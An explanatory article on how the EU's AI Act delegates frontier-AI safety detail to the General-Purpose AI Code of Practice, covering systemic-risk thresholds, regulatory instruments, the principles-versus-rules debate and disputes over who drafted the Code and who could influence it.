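# Co-regulation of frontier AI: how technical safety codes are drafted, updated and enforced

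## Why the law leaves technical detail to others

In co-regulation, a law sets the aims and sanctions, and private parties or experts help write or check the detailed rules. Its most developed use in artificial intelligence is in Europe. The EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, places safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models and states those duties in a few broad sentences. The technical detail is in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"). Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and model developers that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

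### The models in question

The Act, as quoted in the European Commission's guidance, defines a general-purpose AI model roughly as one that can competently do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

"Frontier" is an industry term that overlaps with, but doesn't exactly match, the Act's category of "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the category covers the most advanced models at any given time and any others with an equivalent impact, so a less advanced model with enormous reach could qualify. The models that qualify also change as the technology advances. In December 2024, the Commission counted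 only a handful of companies that developed such models.

The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

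That definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the Act adds a test. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, official online text as of July 2026), a model enters the category if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

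Computing power is a convenient test because a company can work it out before anyone knows what the finished model can do. It is also a crude test because a better training method can produce the same abilities with less computation.

### What the duties require, and what they leave open

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, a provider being the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must do four things:

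- keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it over on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

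Providers of open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The two that matter most here appear in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. Providers must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The other duties are to report serious incidents and keep the model secure against cyberattack.

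The words "assess and mitigate" barely define what a company must do. Suppose two companies finish comparable models in the same month. One gives its model a multiple-choice virology exam, finds the score unremarkable, adds a filter that blocks some questions, and releases the model within the week. The other pays outside biologists to spend two months trying to get the model to help with a dangerous pathogen. They succeed, so the company retrains the model and asks them to try again. Both companies have assessed a risk and done something to mitigate it. A regulator who has only the sentence in Article 55 would struggle to say whether the first company broke the law.

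Besides the choice of test, the Act leaves open how likely a risk must be to count as "possible", whether the assessment must come before training, before release or after every update, whether a company may do the assessment itself, and how much risk may remain after mitigation. The reference to "standardised protocols" is of limited help, because there was no harmonised standard for the duty when it began to apply. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and firms that follow it gain a legal presumption of compliance. Until one appears, the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice for the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

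### When the duties bind

Both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. The Commission describes that year as a period in which the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them about how they assess and mitigate risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to the Commission, providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

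### Why legislators stop at general words

The AI Act's history shows how fast a technical rule can become outdated. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, had no rules on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Parliament and the Council (the body of member-state governments) were still working on the text, and they added rules on these models during the negotiations. Any mandatory tests listed in 2021 would have been designed for other kinds of AI. Legislators did write one prominent number into the new chapter, the 10^25 threshold, but Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

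Developers also know more about their models than regulators because they train them, hold the test results, and see new capabilities months before anyone outside the company. A regulator can demand documents, but it needs staff who can understand them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Legislators seem to share this concern. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires adequate resources for the AI Office, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise.

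A bad rule in a law, such as a required test that no longer measures anything, also stays there until the Parliament and the Council agree to remove it. That can take a long time even when legislators have reason to hurry. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the final act is dated 8 July. The process took nearly eight months, although some of the duties the legislators wanted to postpone were due to start in August.

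These arguments are persuasive, but they support different conclusions. Fast-changing technology is a good reason to keep technical detail out of the statute, but it does not justify letting industry help write that detail, since Commission officials could in principle draft the rules themselves and revise them every year. The case for involving developers rests almost entirely on their expertise, though the companies that know the most also have the most to lose from a strict rule. Technical detail outside the statute will still go out of date unless someone revises it.

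### What open wording costs

The first drawback is uncertainty. A cautious company may spend heavily on tests that the law turns out not to require, while a competitor reads the same sentence narrowly and releases its model earlier. Uncertainty also makes it harder for the regulator to enforce the law. To penalise a company for a poor risk assessment, it would have to show what a good one looked like at the time, and the statute gives little detail on this.

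Uncertainty gets worse when those responsible for the technical detail deliver it late, as has already happened elsewhere in the AI Act. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people by their biometric data, the Act relies on harmonised standards to set out what companies should do, but the standards fell behind schedule. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that this delay, together with slow preparations in the member states, had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and they moved the main duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their dates, but the Code was also late. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, and it came out on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

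The other drawback is political, because whoever fills in the detail decides, in practice, what the duty means. Some of what Article 55 leaves open is technical, such as how to run an adversarial test so that another laboratory can repeat it. But how much risk may remain after mitigation is a judgement about what the public should have to put up with, and expertise in machine learning does not settle it. Both kinds of question are left to the drafters as if they were only technical detail.

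Even a text that is not legally binding can carry this kind of power. In July 2025 the European Commission issued its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out who has to comply with the duties. As the law firm Freshfields points out in its commentary *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the guidelines do not bind anyone, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that disagrees with them therefore risks a fine from the Commission.

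Legislators cannot avoid the problem by refusing to delegate. If they use general words and nobody writes the detail in advance, regulators and judges will have to supply it case by case, probably after something has gone wrong. By delegating, legislators can at least choose who writes the detail and under what supervision.

### The legal vocabulary

EU lawyers have specific names for the ways of supplying the technical detail a law leaves out, and for the procedures involved. The examples below come from the AI Act where possible.

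| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Firms write and police their own rules, with no law behind them | A developer publishes a safety policy that it can rewrite at will |
| Co-regulation | A law sets the aims and the sanctions, and private parties or experts help write or check the detailed rules | The Code, which works alongside the AI Act |
| Soft law | Rules that do not bind by themselves but have practical or indirect legal effects | The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 |
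| Delegated act | A binding Commission measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law | A change to the 10^25 FLOP threshold |
| Implementing act | A binding Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law without changing it | Common rules on labelling AI-generated content, if the Commission finds a code on that subject inadequate |
| Comitology | The procedures by which committees of member-state representatives vote on draft implementing acts | The committee vote on those labelling rules |
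| Supervisory convergence | The work of getting separate regulators to apply the same rules in the same way | Authorities in two countries agree on what counts as a "safety component" |

Delegated acts and implementing acts are based on different articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), and different bodies can block them. They are easy to confuse because the Commission adopts both, both are binding, and some commentary describes both as products of comitology.

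Delegated acts, which are governed by Article 290 TFEU, can alter the text of a law, so the institutions that passed the law keep a veto. Under the AI Act, the Commission notifies the Parliament and the Council of each delegated act, and either can block it by objecting within three months. Either can also extend that period by another three months or revoke the Commission's delegated power. Member-state committees do not vote on delegated acts.

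Article 291 TFEU covers implementing acts, which set out how to apply a law without changing its text. Member states control these acts through representatives who vote on the Commission's draft in committee. The Parliament can comment on the draft but cannot veto it, so the choice between the two kinds of act determines whether the Parliament's elected members can block a technical rule.

Inconsistent supervision is a problem mainly for the products that firms build on frontier models. National authorities supervise many of these AI systems, and two authorities can interpret the same sentence of the Act differently. The Commission alone supervises the general-purpose models themselves, so no other regulator can apply the Act to them differently.

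## Choosing who writes the detail and how exact it should be

Anyone who writes a safety duty must decide how specific the requirement should be and who should write the detail. That could be the legislature, a regulator, a standards body, a group of independent experts or the developer that has to comply. Choosing who writes the detail does not settle how exact it will be, because a standards body can produce a text too vague to follow and a developer can commit itself to a very exact test.

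### A framework for both decisions

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, treats who writes the detail and how exact it should be as separate questions. It starts from an old distinction in the theory of regulation between principles and rules. A principle states an aim, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and leaves firms to work out how to meet it. A rule prescribes a behaviour, such as testing every model under a named protocol. Rules give firms more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. Many requirements fall between the two, and one law can contain both, so the paper considers each requirement separately.

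Four questions set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do experts understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter compared with other aims?
- How closely do the companies' incentives match the public interest?

An exact rule for a poorly understood risk may fail to reduce it, or make companies pay for precautions that achieve nothing. The question about incentives is harder to apply, because a company that would gain from reading a principle narrowly seems to need a strict rule but may also look for loopholes in it. Schuett and colleagues admit that they don't know which effect is larger, though they are sure that such companies need close supervision.

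The choice of who specifies a requirement should depend on which body has the expertise and information, how often the text will need updating, how easily each body can update it, and whose incentives fit the requirement's aim. It should also depend on whether the body that delegates the task can supervise the work or take it back. For example, a regulator should hesitate to let an industry-dominated standards body write important details, especially if the process is opaque and the regulator can't reverse the decision.

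The framework sorts texts into three levels: legislation, regulation by an executive body (which in the EU includes delegated and implementing acts) and voluntary standards. Each level should be more specific than the one above it. The framework has no separate level for codes written by independent experts, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the EU's hierarchy of rules.

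### Nine safety practices

They tried the framework on nine practices that the UK government had listed before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. The list was voluntary, but they treated each practice as a possible legal requirement.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should specify it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policies (a developer's plan for what it will do if its models become dangerous) | Abstract | The developer, while the regulator oversees the policy |
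| Model evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing) | Abstract, even in standards | The developer |
| Reporting on models and incidents | Quite specific | The regulator |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Channels through which outsiders report vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for ordinary flaws; standards bodies and developers for the rest |
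| Marking of AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Standards bodies, with close oversight and developers' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Government institutes for the topics; companies, academics and civil society for the methods |
| Prevention and monitoring of misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for the objectives; developers for the methods |
| Controls on training data | Quite abstract | Standards bodies can recommend practices, but may lack the expertise or access to find the problems |

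Five of the nine are classed as abstract. The five researchers who made these judgements call their framework coarse and say they are substantially uncertain about where many of the requirements belong.

### Three requirements compared

Incident reporting is the easiest of the nine to turn into a specific rule. A regulator can require a company to report that a model failed without understanding why it did. It is fairly clear which kinds of information are useful, and companies have reasons to withhold some of it, such as protecting intellectual property. A workable rule might define which harms must be reported, set a deadline in days and list the facts each report must contain. Schuett and colleagues would let the regulator write the rule after consulting companies and civil society. Regulators routinely collect information, and industry has less influence over them than over standards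 bodies.

Dangerous-capability evaluation is the opposite case. Evaluators test, for instance, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the result depends heavily on "elicitation", the work of drawing out abilities that a model doesn't show at first. They may rephrase the request, give the model software tools, build a program that leads it through the task in stages, or train it further. A model that fails when asked a plain question may succeed with these methods. If a rule had named the multiple-choice virology exam from the earlier example, the company that did the least would have passed.

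The best elicitation methods also vary from model to model, and a developer's staff know which ones work on its models, so Schuett and colleagues want even voluntary standards to stay general about elicitation. A law could name the kinds of capability to test, require independent third parties to take part, and require developers to consider the results when deciding whether to release a model, but it shouldn't prescribe the test itself.

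But the developer also has the most to gain from a weak test. Half-hearted elicitation gives a reassuring result, and an outsider who sees only the score can't easily tell that the testers held back. The framework addresses this through supervision, with the developer choosing the method and someone else judging whether it was good enough.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who steals them can get around the developer's safeguards and use the model for a fraction of what it cost to train. Requirements for protecting weights should be moderately detailed. Ordinary cybersecurity has mature published guidance, but researchers still disagree about which AI-specific attacks are feasible and which defences work, and the right controls depend on how each company has built its systems. National security agencies know a great deal, some of it classified, about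 how foreign states steal secrets. Regulators and standards bodies that can draw on this knowledge may write better requirements than developers would. Developers want to keep their weights from competitors, but they may be unwilling to pay for the level of protection that a government would want against a hostile intelligence service.

These three requirements differ largely because different groups have the relevant knowledge. Regulators know what they need to hear after an incident, developers know how to get the most out of their own models, and security services know the attackers. The seriousness of the possible harm doesn't explain the differences, since a missed bioweapons capability could do far more damage than a late incident report, yet it gets the looser rule.

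### The recommendation, and events since 2024

For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and adding specific rules only where good ones already exist. They say regulators and third parties should watch closely how developers apply the principles. Developers might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying it, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments should urgently build their own expertise, and the requirements should become more rule-like as good practice settles.

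This advice depends on seven stated assumptions. The most important is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That is plausible, but judging takes skilled people, and there are already doubts about whether the AI Office has enough of them. If nobody at the regulator can challenge a developer's interpretation of a principle, that interpretation stands, and the arrangement is close to self-regulation.

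Requirements can also move from rules to principles. US nuclear regulators began with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome. AI regulators lack the head start in expertise over industry that these regulators had, which Schuett and colleagues attribute to the US military having first developed nuclear technology.

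The EU has so far moved in the direction they recommended, from general duties in the Act to a more detailed Code and then to advice on how to interpret the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The Code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets these terms, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations, including a detailed checklist. All this detail was added without changing the duty in the Act.

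The chapter's most exact rule, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, has drawn the kind of criticism the framework predicts. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that the threshold assumes developers make models more capable mainly by scaling up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. "Reasoning" models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a count of training computation may miss that. Caputo also considered the word "model" a risky choice, because danger may come increasingly from agents and larger systems built around models. His suggestion that pretraining was reaching its limits was disputable even then, but his legal point about the threshold holds as long as some of the improvement comes from outside pretraining. The Commission can amend the number, but replacing the word "model"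 would presumably take a new law.

The framework counts ease of updating as an advantage, but it overlooks the risk that if one executive can quickly revise a text, the next can quickly revoke it. This happened in the United States. Schuett and colleagues expected American regulators to write quite specific reporting requirements under Executive Order 14110, which the Biden administration had issued in 2023. Caputo recounts that President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

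Legislators can also be exact about the result they want and leave the method open. The Omnibus of 2026 bans AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe the forbidden images in anatomical detail, but they list cleaning the training data and filtering prompts only as examples of technical safeguards. They could do this because they knew exactly what they wanted to prevent, whereas legislators had no comparably precise picture of the harm from systemic risk.

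### The instruments in the AI Act

The Act gives the Commission and the other participants several ways to supply the missing detail and doesn't specify which to use. The slowest is the harmonised standard. A European standard takes six years to develop on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The first row of the table is an amendment of the Act itself, included for comparison.

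| Instrument | Author | Speed | Legal force | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Nearly eight months for the Omnibus | Binding | Parliament or Council |
| Delegated act | Commission | Drafting time, then three to six months for objections | Binding; can change non-essential parts of the Act | Parliament or Council |
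| Implementing act | Commission | Drafting time, then a committee vote | Binding; can't change the Act | Member states, in committee |
| Guidelines | Commission | No vote needed | Not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them | Nobody has a formal veto |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | About six years on average | Voluntary; gives a presumption of conformity | Participants, by refusing consensus; the Commission, by not publishing the reference |
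| Benchmarks (agreed ways to measure properties such as accuracy) | Stakeholders, with contributions from the AI Board and the scientific panel | No fixed timetable | None of their own | Nobody has a formal veto |
| Code of practice | For the 2025 Code, independent experts working with the AI Office | Just under a year from the call for participants to the final text | Voluntary; helps signatories show compliance | The AI Office and AI Board, by finding it inadequate; developers, by not signing |

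Only the EU institutions issue binding texts. The Commission can consult experts before it adopts a binding act, but it can't let them decide the content. Experts can write a code, but a code is voluntary, so it needs the consent of the firms whose conduct it is supposed to change.

### How codes entered the Act

Neither the Parliament nor the Council asked for codes of practice when they added general-purpose models to the draft law. The Council wanted the requirements for high-risk systems to apply to general-purpose AI once the Commission had set out the detail in an implementing act. The Parliament wanted to write more of the detail into the statute as duties for "foundation models", and made only one of those duties, on environmental impact, depend on a future standard.

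In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", an informal document that does not formally commit a government to its position. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", together with model cards (short documents describing a model). Companies would have to adopt rules, but would write the rules themselves. European standards could follow later.

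Codes then appeared in the text during the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law's final wording. The idea probably came from the three governments' paper, but there is no public record of the talks, so outsiders can't trace who proposed the final wording or what anyone conceded in return.

The governments got only part of what they wanted. The Act keeps binding duties and makes a code one way to show compliance. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. As first adopted, the Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules of its own if nobody finished a code in time or the AI Office found it inadequate. This gave developers good reason to help produce a code, since the Commission's rules might have been stricter and developers would have had less say in them.

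### Why no harmonised standard is in sight

Formally, the Code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard replaces it. In November 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission was delaying work on standards for general-purpose models because it wanted to test the Code first (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*). Companies could be without legal certainty until at least 2030.

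In October 2026 the Commission proposed to speed up European standard-setting in general. The Brussels Times reports that the plan would cut the average time from six years to four and set clearer deadlines. It would also clarify the rules on "common specifications", a back-up when a full standard isn't ready. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it. Even at the new average, a standard that the Commission requested at the end of 2026 would arrive at the end of 2030, compared with the end of 2032 at the old one.

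Waiting to write a detailed standard is easier to defend for evaluations than for incident reporting. If Schuett and colleagues are right about evaluations, a detailed standard today would preserve immature methods and be harder to revise than the Code. The content of incident reporting is clear enough to settle now, but a single decision to postpone standards for the whole chapter delays that standard too.

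Standards might not add much precision. For her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) studied the standards for high-risk systems and interviewed experts on the committee that writes them. She found that standards bodies kept their texts general to avoid hard choices about values, such as what counts as fair. The standards ended up repeating material from the AI ethics charters that came before the Act. This is a problem for the idea that each level of rules is more specific than the one above it.

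Gornet also found that large multinational companies are over-represented in the standards bodies. Their experts tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to take part. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has taken up this issue with the Commission (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Handing the detail to a standards body would therefore not remove the worry about industry influence that the Code already raises.

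### Who decides what "systemic risk" means

Whoever writes the detail may end up defining the law's central term. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that this has happened with "systemic risk". The Act's tests determine whether a model belongs in the category, but they don't specify which harms to look for. "High-impact capabilities", for instance, are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That threshold rises as models improve, and it isn't tied to any particular harm. Developers therefore have to turn to the Code, which they helped to shape, to find out what to assess, and they then carry out much of the assessment themselves.

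Carey expects the companies with the most expertise to narrow the term to risks that they can measure and model. Writing before the Code was final, he cites as evidence a draft that required developers to consider a set of "selected systemic risks" but put risks to fundamental rights on a separate list "for potential consideration". The draft shows that drafters can alter what the law protects by moving an item from one list to another, but it can't show that developers caused the change.

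One reply to Carey is that developers have the knowledge to write the detail. He accepts part of this, agreeing that they have the technical expertise to assess their models and that risk regulators often delegate in this way. His account also overstates companies' formal role, because independent experts drafted the Code, didn't need consensus, and adopted some rules that many participants opposed.

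Whether damage to privacy or to elections belongs on the list of systemic risks is a political question, and so is how much risk may remain after mitigation. It would be better for a public body to choose the risks and for experts to work out how to test for them.

The AI Office came close to suggesting this. In the second draft of the Code, from December 2024, it inserted a note that the Act already defines systemic risk and that the drafters' elaboration "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines". Guidelines would have made the Commission, which answers to the Parliament, openly responsible for the choice. The third draft, from March 2025, still listed the systemic risks in an appendix.

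## Organising the drafting of a code

Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models, sets out very little procedure. It allows the AI Office to invite model providers to take part, lets civil society, academics and others "support the process", and set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The AI Office had to decide for itself whom to admit, who would write the text, who could talk to the writers and what outsiders could read.

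The EU at first leaned towards drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI behind closed doors. Public and political pressure made it open the process, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### From the call to the final text

The AI Office published its call for participants two days before the Act entered into force, and opened a public consultation the same day.

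| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Call for participants; consultation opens |
| 18 September 2024 | Consultation closes with 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary, held online, with nearly 1,000 attendees |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages; comments until 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages; comments until 15 January |
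| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, in four documents; comments until 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline passes |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, in three chapters |

The text went through four rounds of feedback, one before the first draft and one after each of the three drafts. In the round on the first draft, participants met online in their working groups, where they could question the chairs and answer the chairs' polls. They then sent 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs also held a workshop with model providers and presented their work to the AI Board and to a working group of the European Parliament. Thirteen unpaid people weighed the submissions and rewrote the text in the three weeks after comments closed, producing a second draft nearly twice as long as the first.

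The third draft of the Code came out in 2025, about three weeks later than planned. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from the time of the delay, explains that the chairs wanted to reflect the feedback and make the text legally robust. The longest gap between versions was the four months from the third draft to the final text, when no further draft was made public. The Code missed its legal deadline by almost ten weeks.

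The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups, and anyone could join more than one. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against them, and risk management inside companies. This division fitted the Act poorly, because Article 55 treats the duties on systemic risk together. In the end, the three groups on systemic risk produced a single chapter on safety and security, and the first group's work was split into separate chapters on transparency and copyright.

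### Who held the pen

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts. The European AI Office chose them from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set three criteria: expertise, the ability to do the job, and independence, which ruled out any financial or other interest that could affect a candidate's impartiality. The job was unpaid and involved weekly commitments and "intensive working periods".

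Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* names three of the thirteen chairs. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, led the group on technical measures against systemic risk. Marietje Schaake is an expert on AI governance, and Alexander Peukert is a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright. Most of the thirteen came from computer science or AI governance, and only the copyright chairs were lawyers. Most worked outside the EU, at institutions such as Stanford, Oxford and the University of Montréal.

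The chairs had more power than the call suggested. It asked them to "synthesise" what participants submitted, and asked participants to look for common ground. But participants had no vote, and the final text had to reflect their submissions only "as far as possible", so the chairs could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and sometimes did.

The AI Office kept a good deal of influence. Its officials wrote the consultation questions, designed the rounds, published the drafts and gave the chairs legal advice throughout. They described their role as "pivotal" on the European Commission's web page about the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They didn't always get the text they wanted, which is some evidence that the chairs were independent.

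The AI Office also never appointed the coordinating chair promised in the call, who was meant to keep the groups' texts consistent. Peukert believes this helped cause the texts to diverge, and the third draft supports his view. Its copyright section, written by two law professors, is in dense legal prose, while its safety section runs to 61 pages and includes diagrams and a glossary.

Dividing a code into separate modules can be useful. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* recommended this so that the less controversial modules could be finished early and each could be revised without reopening the others. The final Code has three separate chapters, but they were all published on the same day, so the easier parts did not come out before the harder ones.

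### Other ways to draft

Having independent experts draft a text like this seems to be new in EU law. The AI Office could have followed one of three older methods, which differ mainly in who must agree to the text.

European standards bodies work by consensus. A "convenor" prepares drafts of a standard but must also bring the committee to agreement. Firms are more likely to follow a text that their own experts have accepted, but a few determined objectors can delay it. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. In September 2025 the technical board that oversees the work was still taking decisions to help the committee deliver them, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Code took less than a year, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because the standards cover a much wider range of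 products.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, companies or their associations can write their own codes, sometimes with hired consultants, and a data protection authority decides whether to approve them. Because the companies control the draft throughout, it is clear who is responsible for it, but there is a risk that they only write down what they already do.

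Agency drafting is the simplest method, and the AI Office used it alongside the Code to write the template for the training data summary that the Act requires providers to publish. Officials presented their preliminary ideas to the Code's participants and took written comments. Every provider has to use the template, whether or not it signs the Code, and the AI Office is clearly responsible for what it contains. But officials can only draft well what they understand, and an evaluation of a frontier model for dangerous capabilities is much harder to specify than a disclosure form.

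| Method | Whose agreement the text needs | What speaks for it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | The committee's, by consensus | Industry experts have already accepted the text | Missed deadlines; wording vague enough for everyone to accept |
| Industry code | The companies', then the authority's | Clear responsibility and close knowledge of the business | Commitments that change nobody's behaviour |
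| Agency | Only the agency's | Speed; a public body answers for the text | Requirements that engineers can't carry out |
| Independent experts | The experts' while drafting; companies and public bodies must accept the result | Experts can adopt a rule that industry opposes | Nobody can establish who decided what |

Independent experts were a sensible choice to write the safety chapter. The AI Office lacked the staff to write it alone, a consensus committee would almost certainly have missed the August 2025 deadline, and an industry-written code would have let the companies set the standard for judging their own tests. The case for using independent experts is weaker for the transparency chapter, which consists largely of documentation requirements that officials could have drafted themselves, as they did the template.

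It is also harder to secure independence for a whole process than for thirteen people. The AI Office hired a consortium to support the drafting, made up of the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign for less corporate influence on EU policy, were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman.

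According to their earlier investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, much of the contractors' work was organising meetings and communications, but insiders said that the consortium also reviewed or summarised written submissions. A chair with 354 submissions and three weeks may read only the summaries, so the summariser's independence matters nearly as much as the chair's. Christoph Demmke, a public management scholar whom the groups consulted, cautioned that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

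### Whom to admit

The AI Office set different entry conditions for each group. Model providers and other companies had to have operations in the EU or show genuine plans for them. Civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations needed a presence in the EU and had to represent a wider group affected by the Code. Academics needed only relevant expertise. They could live anywhere and took part as individuals. All organisations had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists.

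These conditions produced a plenary of mostly academics and individual experts. CSIS reports that they made up more than two-thirds of the participants, while industry made up 21 percent and model providers 4 percent. That leaves at most about 8 percent for everyone else, including civil society.

Both sides complained about the balance of participants. Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, cited the 4 percent figure to argue that the companies bound by the rules deserved a larger role. But participants never voted, so their numbers mattered less than who could speak to the chairs and for how long.

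Hardly anyone could speak in a meeting with hundreds of people. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the organisers usually took the top ten. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants couldn't unmute themselves. Nicole Pfister Fetz, the head of the European Writers' Council, asked for a list of individual participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

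Open admission brings in objections that a small group would miss and makes the result harder to dismiss as a private deal. A small committee can argue a point through and send a draft back the same week, but the people it left out may attack the result. In an overcrowded process, written comments become the only way to be heard, which favours organisations with large policy teams. Many civil society groups had only one or two people following the entire process. Some gave up, including Reporters Without Borders, which walked out.

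### Who gets to meet the drafters

The most heated dispute about the process was over workshops that only model providers could attend. The call had announced from the start that each drafting round would include one. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) described them as a chance for providers to talk directly with the chairs. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

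According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the reported list of invitees included 15 US companies, nearly half of the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Civil society groups had asked for their own workshop and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

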